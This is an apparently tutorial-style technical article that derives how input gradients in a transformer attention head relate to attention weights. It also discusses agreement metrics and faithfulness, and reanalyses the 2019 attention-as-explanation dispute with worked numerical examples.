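# Attention weights and input gradients in transformers: when one can be written in terms of the other

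## Attention weights, input gradients and what it means for them to agree

A transformer is a type of neural network, now the standard one for processing text. It combines information from different parts of its input by taking weighted averages, and the weights are called attention weights. Since each weight belongs to a particular piece of the input, many researchers explain the model's output by treating the words with large weights as the ones that mattered. Another common method uses the gradient of the output with respect to each word, which measures how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent the word change slightly. Words with large gradients are treated as important.

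Attention weights and input gradients are both still used to score words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which proposes a newer scoring method, compares it with both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Attention is popular partly because it takes little extra computation, since it reuses weights that the model computes anyway, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out. Gradients need an extra backward pass through the network, although Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that this takes little computation and only one line of code. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains predictions at all. They less often notice that the two quantities are mathematically related, and that in simple models the gradient can be written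 exactly as a formula containing the attention weights.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative might receive the review "slow but moving". It splits the text into three tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token t by a list of numbers e_t, the token's embedding. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a classifier in which the embedding is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for its position, so the same word has different embeddings at different places in the text.

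An attention head, the unit that does the averaging, multiplies each embedding by two matrices that the model learned in training. One product is the token's key, k_t = W_k e_t, and the other is its value, v_t = W_v e_t. The head also needs a query q, a vector of the same length d as the keys. In Lopardo and colleagues' classifier the query comes from a special token that the model adds to every text for the purpose of classification. Comparing the query with a key gives the token's score:

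s_t = q·k_t / √d

The dot between q and k_t stands for the dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights,

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1.

The head's output is the weighted average of the values, o = Σ_t α_t v_t. A last learned vector w turns this into the prediction f = w·o, a single number, and the model classifies the review as positive if f is above zero. It helps to give w·v_t its own symbol, c_t, because the prediction is then simply f = Σ_t α_t c_t. The weight α_t sets how much of token t enters the average, while c_t is what the token's value contributes per unit of attention, and it can be negative. With invented numbers, the review might look like this:

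| Token | Score s_t | Attention weight α_t | c_t | α_t c_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1.10 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| but | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| moving | 1.79 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

The last column adds up to f = 0.6, so the model calls the review positive.

### How the weights respond to a score

Much of what follows rests on one derivative, which describes how the attention weight of a token u changes when the score of a token t changes:

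∂α_u/∂s_t = α_u (1[u = t] − α_t)

The bracket 1[u = t] equals 1 if u and t are the same token and 0 otherwise. So when token t's score rises, its weight grows at the rate α_t(1 − α_t). The weight of every other token u falls at the rate α_u α_t, in proportion to its current weight.

In the example, raising the score of "moving" increases its weight at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The weights of "slow" and "but" fall at rates of 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 0.24 because the weights must always sum to 1. Weights close to 0 or 1 barely change when their own scores change, since α_t(1 − α_t) is then almost zero. This product is largest, at one quarter, for a token that holds half of the attention.

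Changing the embedding of "moving" changes both its value and its key. The new key changes the token's score, which changes its attention weight and those of "slow" and "but".

### Treating a quantity as constant

Some explanation methods deliberately ignore part of the derivative. For example, y = x · x has derivative 2x, which is 6 at x = 3. If we treat the left-hand x as a constant equal to 3, the derivative of 3 · x is 3, half the true figure, although y is still 9. Treating a quantity as constant changes only the derivative, not the model's output, because one of the routes by which x affects y is no longer counted. Programmers can do this in deep-learning software by marking a quantity so that no derivative passes through it.

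When Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention with gradients in *Attention is not Explanation*, they disconnected the computation at the attention module, so their gradients measured how the prediction changes with the input while the attention weights stay fixed. We call this frozen attention. Editing a token would ordinarily change the weights too, so a gradient with frozen attention captures only part of the model's response to the edit.

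### One number per token

To compare the two kinds of explanation, one needs a single number per token from each, and there are several ways to get it.

A model usually has several attention heads, each with its own weights. The common ways to get a single weight for each token are to average its weights over the heads or to take the largest, and these can rank tokens differently. If a second head gives "slow", "but" and "moving" the weights 0.62, 0.03 and 0.35, the averages are 0.46, 0.065 and 0.475, and "moving" ranks highest. The maxima are 0.62, 0.10 and 0.60, and "slow" ranks highest.

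The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the prediction with respect to one token's embedding, so it has as many entries as the embedding. Lopardo and colleagues list four ways to reduce this gradient to one number. Suppose an embedding has two entries, (1, 0.5), and the input gradient is (3, −4).

- The mean of the gradient's entries is −0.5.
- The L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, is 7.
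- The L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, is 5. "Gradient norm" below means this one unless the text says otherwise.
- Gradient × input, the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.

The same gradient gives a negative score, a small positive score and two larger scores that could never have been negative. Bastings and Filippova describe the norm as a measure of sensitivity and gradient × input as a measure of saliency. The norm measures how strongly the output would react to a change in the token's embedding, while gradient × input is meant to measure what the token contributes as it stands. If an embedding were all zeros, gradient × input would be zero however large the gradient. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, list the handling of zero-valued inputs among the known weaknesses of gradient methods. Another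 is that shifting all inputs by a constant can change the scores without changing the prediction.

In a review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an illustration, every method they tried marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only gradient × input and LIME gave it a negative score. LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. Only attention ranked "popular" first, and it did so whether they averaged it over heads or took the maximum.

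### Same order, same sign, same total

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what it means for two explanations to disagree. Of these, 21 mentioned different top features, 18 a different order among the top features and 19 a different direction of effect. All but one thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Researchers who study attention have mostly compared order.

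The usual measure of order is Kendall's τ. Go through every pair of tokens and check whether the two methods rank the pair the same way (a concordant pair) or opposite ways (a discordant pair). With n tokens and no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

τ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If attention ranks the example's words "moving", "slow", "but", and the gradient norm ranks them "slow", "moving", "but", then two pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ = 1/3. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) defines the agreement of two methods on a dataset as the mean of τ over its examples.

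When scores are signed, their agreement with attention can depend on whether tokens are ranked by signed value or by absolute value. In the last column of the table above, "slow" has −0.6 and "but" has 0. Ranking by signed value puts "slow" last and gives a τ of 1/3 with attention, while ranking by absolute value puts it second and gives a τ of 1. Krishna and colleagues rank by absolute value, which makes sense if the ranking is meant to show how much a token matters in either direction.

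τ also counts every pair equally, although most words in a text matter little. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method scores the first six words 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.06, and "great" 1.00. The other scores the same six words from 0.06 down to 0.01, and "great" 0.80. Most people would say that the two methods agree, but τ is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 pairs are reversed. Pearson's r, which measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores, is 0.99.

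Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend r, which was mostly well above τ on their datasets. For a recurrent network on IMDb film reviews, the agreement between two attribution methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, was 0.28 by τ and 0.60 by r. But a higher figure isn't necessarily better, and r has the opposite weakness, since a single very large score can make it high, as the score for "great" does here. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's r in their 2022 experiments and report results similar to those with τ. It seems safest to treat a low τ on a long text as a reason to look at which words changed rank.

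Attention weights cannot agree in sign with a signed score on tokens that count against the prediction, such as "slow" in the example, because the weights are never negative, and neither are their averages or maxima over heads. This is true even when the rankings match perfectly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They replaced the token with the largest explanation score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the score's sign implied. With raw attention, confidence should have fallen, but it rose in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images, which means that the most attended token had counted against the prediction.

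Multiplying each attention weight by the derivative of the prediction with respect to that weight cut these figures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Liu and colleagues credit the derivative's sign, which surely explains part of the drop. But the figures also fell, to 15%, 7% and 25%, when they used only the derivative's absolute value, so some of the improvement must come from picking a better token.

The remaining sense of agreement concerns totals. For some methods, the token scores add up to the model's output, a property called conservation. The products α_t c_t in the example have this property because they sum to 0.6, the value of f. A head's attention weights sum to 1 whatever the model predicts, so they can be read as shares of attention but not of the prediction.

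### Agreement and faithfulness

Even if attention weights and input gradients agreed on some model, in order and even in sign, that would not show that either is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, adopt a definition in which an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour for the input in question. Faithfulness is distinct from plausibility, which is whether an explanation convinces a human reader. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) object in *Order in the Court* that, unless one knows the true ranking, a rank correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

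Jukić and colleagues argue that when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful, because a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a given decision. Neely and colleagues reject that premise because a ranking may capture only a small part of what a model does, and many rankings could be equally faithful. Neely and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least where the methods measure different things. The gradient norm measures how strongly the output would react to a change in a token, while gradient × input measures how much the token contributes, so the two can rank the same tokens differently without either being wrong.

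Tests of faithfulness don't automatically settle such cases either. Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures whether the prediction holds when only the highlighted words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures whether it weakens when they are removed. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change when the input is perturbed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when, for example, a model needs only one word of praise to call a review positive. In "superb and wonderful", the word "superb" is sufficient by itself, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction because "wonderful" remains.

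Another reason for caution is that two methods may agree because they are built from the same parts. Neely and colleagues therefore left comparisons between a method and its close variant out of their averages. Attention and gradients aren't independent measurements either, though they are not close variants. In a model with a single layer of attention, the input gradient contains the attention weight as a factor, so some correlation between the two can arise from the algebra alone.

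## One attention head with a fixed query: the gradient derived in full

In the head that classified "slow but moving", changing one word's embedding affects the prediction through the word's value and key. In self-attention, each token also supplies a query, which adds a query term to the gradient. We assume for now that the query q does not depend on token t. This holds for every word in the classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, because its query comes from the special classification token. We can then derive the whole input gradient in a few lines of calculus.

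### The value term and the key term

The prediction is f = Σ_u α_u c_u, and the embedding e_t affects both c_t and, through the score s_t, all the attention weights. By the product rule,

∇f = α_t ∇c_t + Σ_u c_u ∇α_u,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to e_t. No other token's c_u needs a derivative, because the other values don't depend on e_t.

Since c_t = w·(W_v e_t) = (W_v^T w)·e_t, where T marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, the gradient of c_t is the vector W_v^T w. In the same way, the score s_t = q·(W_k e_t)/√d has the gradient W_k^T q/√d. Both vectors are the same for every token, so it helps to give them short names:

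r_v = W_v^T w and r_k = W_k^T q/√d.

Adding a small vector δ to the embedding changes c_t by r_v·δ and the score by r_k·δ.

The attention weights depend on e_t only through s_t. Using the softmax derivative, ∂α_u/∂s_t = α_u(1[u = t] − α_t), the second part of the gradient becomes

Σ_u c_u ∇α_u = Σ_u c_u α_u (1[u = t] − α_t) r_k = (α_t c_t − α_t Σ_u α_u c_u) r_k = α_t (c_t − f) r_k.

The last step holds because Σ_u α_u c_u is f. Putting the two parts together,

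∇f = α_t W_v^T w + (α_t/√d)(c_t − f) W_k^T q.

The value term, α_t W_v^T w, measures how the prediction changes with the token's value when all the attention weights are held fixed. It points in the same direction for every token, and its length is proportional to the token's attention weight.

The key term, (α_t/√d)(c_t − f) W_k^T q, measures how the prediction changes when a change in the token's key shifts attention towards or away from that token. Its sign depends on c_t − f, the token's contribution per unit of attention minus the weighted average over all tokens. More attention to a token raises the prediction only if its contribution is above that average. The key term is small for a token that already has nearly all of the attention, because the average is then close to c_t.

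Lopardo and colleagues published the formula for a model with several heads. *Context Staircase* (2026), which studies how token embeddings change during training, divides the gradient in a similar way, into a value path, a key-score contribution and a query-score contribution.

### The gradient with respect to a score

The factor in front of r_k in the key term is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the token's score:

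∂f/∂s_t = α_t (c_t − f).

For "slow but moving", with f = 0.6, it takes these values:

| Token | α_t | c_t | c_t − f | ∂f/∂s_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −0.78 |
| but | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| moving | 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.84 |

We can check the figure for "moving" using the rates found earlier. As its score rises, the weights of "moving", "slow" and "but" change at rates of 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so the prediction changes at a rate of 0.24 × 2 + (−0.18) × (−2) + (−0.06) × 0 = 0.84. Nearly half of this comes from the drop in attention to "slow".

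The word "but" contributes nothing because its c_t is zero, yet raising its score lowers the prediction. The higher score shifts attention to "but" from the other words, which on balance were raising the prediction.

The three derivatives sum to zero for any text, because Σ_t α_t c_t − f Σ_t α_t = f − f = 0. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so it doesn't change the prediction either.

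The derivative with respect to an attention weight is different. If we treat the weights as free variables, f = Σ_t α_t c_t gives

∂f/∂α_t = c_t,

which is −2 for "slow", 0 for "but" and 2 for "moving". This derivative describes raising one weight while the others stay the same, so that the weights would add up to more than 1. No edit to the text can do that, because a score has to pass through the softmax before it affects anything.

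The gap between the two derivatives can be large. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the score derivative as a sum of differences between tokens, which in the present notation is

∂f/∂s_t = α_t Σ_{u≠t} α_u (c_t − c_u).

A difference matters only if the other token has a sizeable weight and a different c_u. In a small example from Edin and colleagues, three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. For each attended token, the derivative of the output is 1 with respect to its weight and 0 with respect to its score. Removing one of these tokens' scores doesn't change the output, because its attention moves to the other attended token, which has the same value. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Removing both scores does change the output.

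They also prove a bound for the case where all tokens with a weight above a small threshold ε contribute equally. The score derivative of any such token is at most ε α_t times the sum of its differences from the remaining tokens, so it shrinks towards zero with ε.

To see how often this happens in real language models, Edin and colleagues looked at the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by α_t ∂f/∂α_t. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the derivatives with respect to those weights were nearly equal. They found self-repair in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds chosen only to get a set of cases to plot, so they show little more than that self-repair is common.

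In the single head, self-repair removes only the key term. If "superb" and "wonderful" share the attention equally and have the same c_t, both keep a value term of 0.5 r_v, so their gradients are not zero. It's debatable whether the missing key term is a mistake. A derivative describes a change to one token, and here the attention moved by changing one token has no effect on the output. Edin and colleagues designed their method to estimate the effect of changing several scores together, and they accept that the right choice depends on the causal question.

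### The same quantity in training code

Training software has to compute ∂f/∂s_t anyway. To train a model, it works backwards from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, and finds the derivative of the loss with respect to each intermediate quantity. *FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a fast way of computing attention on graphics processors, gives the step through the softmax as

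dS_ij = P_ij (dP_ij − D_i), with dP_ij = do_i·v_j and D_i = do_i·o_i.

Here P_ij is the attention weight of query i on token j, o_i is the head's output for that query, and do_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The single head has one query, and if we differentiate the prediction instead of the loss, do_i is w. Then dP_ij = w·v_t = c_t and D_i = w·o = f, so the code's formula becomes α_t (c_t − f).

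The average Σ_t α_t c_t runs over every token in the text, but the identity D_i = do_i·o_i lets code compute it from two vectors of length d, without holding a whole row of attention weights in fast memory. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) writes the same formula for the softmax step in matrix form, covering all tokens at once, as ds = (diag(p) − pp^T) dp. Newer code still uses it, for example *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026).

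In a model with a single output f, taking gradients of the loss instead of f makes little difference. If the loss depends only on f, this multiplies every gradient by the same number, the derivative of the loss with respect to f. For the usual logistic loss and a review whose correct label is positive, this number is about −0.35 at f = 0.6, so the gradients change sign and their norms shrink, but the ranking of the norms stays the same.

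Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, use the formula to explain how attention develops during training. They call a token's difference from the average its advantage, with the sign chosen so that positive means a lower loss. Training raises the scores of tokens whose values reduce the loss by more than the current average. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) states the same rule. The derivative with respect to a token's value is also proportional to its attention weight, so tokens that gain attention then have their values adjusted more strongly. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. Their simulations used small synthetic tasks, but if the loop also operates in large models, attention and contribution would tend to align during training.

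In low-precision arithmetic, the computed score derivatives may no longer add up to zero. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter transformer on 50 billion tokens, using a later version of FlashAttention and the 16-bit number format BF16. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 nats (units of natural-log loss) above that of a matched run with 32-bit attention. Recomputing attention's backward pass in 32-bit arithmetic for just two layers removed almost all of the excess gradient.

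They traced the problem to two rounding errors. The code computes D_i, which plays the role of f, from a rounded copy of the head's output. If D_i is too large by some amount, every score derivative is too small by that amount times α_t. The code also rounds the score derivatives themselves. In a four-token example, the exact derivatives are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. Rounding turns the first into 1, so they add up to −3/1024 instead of 0. All four keys have the same first entry, 65,536, which should cancel out of the gradient with respect to the query. After scaling by 1/8, the first entry of that gradient is −24 instead of 0.

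A milder form of this could affect anyone who computes input gradients in 16-bit arithmetic. When the query is fixed, a token's gradient depends on the rounded score derivative but not on the sum over keys. After repairing the error in the saved output, Chen and colleagues still measured a median error of 13% in the gradients with respect to keys, and restoring the zero sum cut it to 0.37%. They measured this in the two affected layers, where almost every query put nearly all of its attention on a single token. For that token, c_t − f is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. In models trained with accurate gradients, the layers did not reach this state, and the same code produced only ordinary rounding errors.

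### When the gradient norm ranks tokens as attention does

Both terms of the gradient contain α_t, so we can take it out:

∇f = α_t g_t, with g_t = r_v + (c_t − f) r_k.

Lopardo and colleagues describe the gradient as linear in α to a first approximation, and suggest that this explains some of its correlation with attention. For one head, the factor α_t is exact, but g_t varies by token and depends on all the weights through f.

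The gradient norm is α_t |g_t|, where the bars denote the length of a vector. So token i has a larger gradient norm than token j exactly when

α_i/α_j > |g_j|/|g_i|,

provided g_i is not zero. A token with more attention can still rank lower if its g is short enough. To know when this cannot happen, we need a limit on how much |g_t| varies. The bound that follows, like the three-token example after it, is our own working and not a published result.

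Let M be the largest value of |c_t − f| in the text, and let ρ = M |r_k|/|r_v|. This is the largest size that any token's key term reaches relative to its value term. The length of a sum of two vectors lies between the difference and the sum of their lengths, so

|r_v| (1 − ρ) ≤ |g_t| ≤ |r_v| (1 + ρ).

If ρ is below 1, the ratio |g_j|/|g_i| is at most (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Token i therefore has the larger gradient norm whenever

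α_i/α_j > (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

If each token in the attention ranking passes this test against the one just below it, the two rankings are identical. The test can also be written in terms of scores, because α_i/α_j = exp(s_i − s_j). Passing requires a difference between neighbouring scores of 0.20 at ρ = 0.1, 1.10 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.94 at ρ = 0.9.

In "slow but moving", M is 2.6, and neighbouring attention weights differ by factors of 2 and 3. If r_k is a tenth as long as r_v, then ρ is 0.26 and the required factor is 1.70, so the gradient norm must rank the words as attention does. If r_k is a fifth as long, the required factor rises to 3.17 and the bound no longer guarantees the same ranking. The rankings might still match, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

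The bound is tighter when r_v and r_k are perpendicular, meaning that the change to an embedding that most affects its c_t has no effect on its score. The key term then cannot cancel the value term, so the length |g_t| lies between |r_v| and |r_v|√(1 + ρ²). A factor of √(1 + ρ²) between neighbouring weights is therefore enough, even when ρ is above 1.

When the two vectors are parallel, the terms can cancel completely. In a text of two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings 1.278 and 0, and with r_v = r_k = 1, each token's score and c_t both equal its embedding. The attention weights are 0.782 and 0.218, and f is 1.00. The second token's gradient is 0.218 × (1 + 0 − 1) = 0, even though the token receives over a fifth of the attention. A small increase in its embedding raises f by increasing its own c_t, but it also shifts attention away from the first token, whose c_t is larger, and to first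 order this lowers f by the same amount.

The two methods are more likely to agree on a text when its tokens contribute similar amounts, since M can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest c_t, and when the attention weights are well separated. In a long text, many tokens will have nearly equal weights, and small differences in |g_t| can then reorder them. The two methods will therefore probably agree more often on which few tokens matter most than on the order of the rest.

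### Gradient × input and frozen attention

Since r_v·e_t = c_t and r_k·e_t = s_t, gradient × input is

e_t·∇f = α_t [c_t + s_t (c_t − f)].

(Many models also add a constant vector, called a bias, to the keys and values. The formula for the gradient stays the same, but c_t and s_t in this formula must then leave out the part that comes from the bias where they stand for r_v·e_t and r_k·e_t.)

The attention weight is still a factor, but now it multiplies a bracket that can be large, small or negative, so there is no reason to expect a ranking by gradient × input to follow attention unless the bracket varies little between tokens. The formula also contains the score s_t itself. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so their absolute level affects gradient × input but not the prediction.

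Freezing attention removes the key term and leaves the gradient α_t W_v^T w, whose norm is α_t |r_v|. Since |r_v| is the same for every token, the norm is exactly proportional to attention. Ranking tokens by gradient norm therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by attention, whatever the values are.

Gradient × input with frozen attention is α_t c_t, which is what the token adds to the prediction at the current weights. Because c_t is also ∂f/∂α_t in this model, multiplying each attention weight by the derivative of the prediction with respect to that weight gives the same number. Liu and colleagues used a product of this kind to give attention a sign.

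### An example with three tokens

Suppose that each embedding has two entries, the first of which is the token's score and the second its c_t. This amounts to choosing r_k = (1, 0) and r_v = (0, 1). For the three embeddings (2, 0.2), (1, 1.0) and (0, −2.0), the prediction is f ≈ 0.198, and the explanation scores are as follows:

| Token | e_t = (s_t, c_t) | Attention α_t | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | α_t c_t |
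|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.2) | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| B | (1, 1.0) | 0.245 | 0.314 | 0.441 | 0.245 |
| C | (0, −2.0) | 0.090 | 0.217 | −0.180 | −0.180 |

The gradient norm and the attention weight both rank the tokens in the order A, B, C, but their values differ considerably for C. C's gradient is α_t (c_t − f, 1) ≈ (−0.198, 0.090). The first entry, the key term, is more than twice the magnitude of the second because C contributes so much less than the average that shifting even a little attention to it would noticeably lower the prediction. C's gradient norm is therefore 2.4 times its attention weight. For A, c_t is almost equal to f, so the norm and the weight are the same to three decimals.

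The largest |c_t − f| here is 2.198, so ρ is well above 1 and the general bound doesn't guarantee the match. But r_v and r_k are perpendicular, so the tighter bound applies, and it requires neighbouring weights to differ by a factor of √(1 + 2.198²) ≈ 2.41. Neighbouring scores are 1 apart, so the weights differ by a factor of e ≈ 2.72, which is enough to guarantee the match.

If we lower A's score from 2 to 1.1, the attention weights and gradient norms no longer give the same order. The attention weights become 0.447, 0.404 and 0.149, still in the order A, B, C. The gradient norms become 0.447, 0.519 and 0.359, which puts B first. B's gradient is larger than A's because B's g is 1.28 times as long, while A now has only 1.11 times as much attention.

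In the original example, gradient × input ranks B first. Its Kendall's τ with attention is 1/3 when ranking by signed value and −1/3 by absolute value. A has most of the attention but contributes little per unit of attention. Freezing attention doesn't recover the attention ranking (see the last column of the table), but it does make the scores add up to f. Without freezing, they add up to 0.397. This discrepancy matters more in models with normalisation layers.

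In the same example, subtracting 2 from the first entry of every embedding changes the tokens' scores to 0, −1 and −2 but leaves the attention weights, the prediction, the gradients and their norms unchanged. Gradient × input changes to 0.133, 0.048 and 0.216, so C's gradient × input score, which was negative before, is now the largest of the three. It would therefore be unwise to read much into the sign or rank of a gradient × input score without knowing where the zero point of the embeddings lies.

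### From small changes to replacing a word

The gradient describes very small changes to an embedding, but people usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent or different. For a single head, we can also calculate the effect of such a change. If we replace "moving" in the review with a neutral word that has s_t = 0 and c_t = 0, the attention weights of the three words go from 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the prediction falls by 1.8, from 0.6 to −1.2.

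*DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for explaining the outputs of language models, compares two runs of a model in this way and splits the change in an attention head's output into parts. In the review, they are:

- The change in values at the old attention weights, which is 0.6 × (0 − 2) = −1.2.
- The change in attention weights at the old values, which is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 − 0.4 × 2 = −1.4.
- The interaction between the two changes, which is (−0.4) × (−2) = 0.8.

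The interaction is positive because the attention on "moving" and its value both fall, so the other two parts count some of the same loss twice. *DeltaTrace* splits the interaction equally between values and attention, which gives totals of −0.8 for values and −1.0 for attention.

The gradient has no interaction term. It predicts a change of −1.2 from the value term and about −1.5 from the key term, or −2.7 in total. This total is the negative of the gradient × input score for "moving", because the neutral word's score and c_t are both zero. The estimate is one and a half times the true change, and almost all of the error comes from the missing interaction.

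Freezing attention gives an estimate of −1.2, which happens to be closer to −1.8 than the full gradient's estimate. For a small enough edit, the full gradient would be more accurate, unless the key term is zero, in which case the two estimates are equal. When the edit replaces a whole word, either estimate can be closer, depending on how much the attention weights change.

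## The recurrent and averaging classifiers behind the 2019 dispute over attention

The gradient formula for one head assumes that each token's value depends on that token alone. Most classifiers in the 2019 dispute over attention break this assumption, because a recurrent network processes the whole text before the attention head averages the values. Jain and Wallace, whose paper helped start the dispute, also tested a simpler model that satisfies the assumption. The formula may explain why attention agreed far better with gradients in that model.

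### Measuring agreement with two encoders

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven binary classification datasets. The datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews (SST, which has single sentences, and IMDB), the topics of news articles and newsgroup posts (AG News and 20 Newsgroups), tweets about side effects of drugs, and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries (Diabetes and Anemia). They also trained models on several question-answering tasks and on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

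In every model, an encoder turns the embeddings into one hidden state h_t per token, and the attention head takes a weighted average of these states. They take the place of the value vectors, so c_t = w·h_t. The main encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and carries a memory as it goes, so any word can influence any hidden state. The "average" encoder multiplies each embedding by a matrix and replaces negative entries with zero (ReLU), so its h_t depends only on token t.

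For each text, they took these steps:

1. Run the model and record the attention weights and the output y.
2. Write each word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Differentiate y with respect to that 1 while holding the attention weights fixed, and take the absolute value as the word's score.
3. Compute Kendall's τ between the scores and the attention weights.
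4. Delete each word in turn, measure how much the output changes, and compute τ between these changes and the attention weights.

The table gives the mean τ between attention and gradients for six of the datasets, with one figure for each of the two classes:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | τ with BiLSTM | τ with average encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 |
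| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means the two methods put 70% of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.69 means about 85%.

Jain and Wallace explain in their appendix that they held attention fixed to measure how much the output changes when a word changes slightly but keeps the same attention weight, which is the weight a reader sees in a heatmap. This choice leaves out the key term, but it is unlikely to explain the low figures for the BiLSTM. Deleting a word lets the attention weights readjust, and the deletion scores agreed with attention about as poorly, with a τ of 0.34 and 0.33 on SST, 0.05 and 0.14 on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.42 and 0.44 on Anemia.

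### Why the average encoder gives a high τ

Changing the 1 in a word's one-hot vector scales the word's whole embedding, so the derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the embedding with the gradient. Jain and Wallace's score is therefore the absolute value of gradient × input with frozen attention. For a two-label task, y is the sigmoid of f, so using y instead of f multiplies all the scores in a text by the same number and doesn't affect their order.

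With the average encoder, the formula for frozen attention applies almost unchanged. ReLU either keeps an entry or sets it to zero, so a small rescaling of the embedding rescales the hidden state in proportion. The score is then proportional to α_t |c_t|, where c_t again leaves out any bias and depends on no token other than t.

Sharing the factor α_t is enough to produce a sizeable τ. Suppose that |c_t| is independent of attention but varies between tokens by equally large factors. In half of all pairs of tokens, the attention weights differ by a larger factor than the values of |c_t|, so the token with more attention has the larger product α_t|c_t|. In the other half, the token with the larger |c_t| has the larger product, and half the time it also has more attention. Three quarters of the pairs are then concordant, which makes τ 0.5. This is our own rough calculation, but it gives a baseline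 for the 0.65 to 0.81 that Jain and Wallace found on the two-label datasets. For τ to exceed 0.5, either attention must vary more than |c_t|, or the model must tend to give more attention to words with a larger |c_t|.

### What changes when the encoder mixes words

With a BiLSTM, the prediction is still f = Σ_i α_i c_i, but each c_i now depends on many words. Let m_it be the dot product of word t's embedding with the gradient of c_i with respect to that embedding. It measures how much word t affects what position i contributes. Gradient × input with frozen attention becomes

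e_t·∇f = Σ_i α_i m_it.

The word's own attention weight α_t multiplies only one term of this sum, m_tt. The other terms contain the attention weights of other positions.

For example, if word t has an effect m_t on its own position and half that effect on every other position, the sum is m_t (0.5 + 0.5 α_t). For two words with attention weights of 0.1 and 0.01, the factor in parentheses differs by only 9%, so the order of their scores depends almost entirely on m_t. If a word affected all positions equally, the sum would not depend on its attention weight.

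This account is an inference from the formula, since Jain and Wallace didn't measure the quantities m_it. They suggested a similar explanation, that the trouble comes from computing attention on hidden states that all words may influence and then presenting the weights as if they belonged to the original words. The account leaves some of the variation unexplained. If mixing simply grew with the length of a text, τ should be lowest for Anemia, but it is lowest for the much shorter posts in 20 Newsgroups.

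Jain and Wallace considered whether noise from the many unimportant words in a text might be lowering τ. They pointed out that the same noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and deletion scores, which was about 0.2 to 0.25 higher on average, and the agreement in the average encoder. These are good reasons to think that noise isn't the whole explanation. But they acknowledged that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

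### Different attention, same prediction

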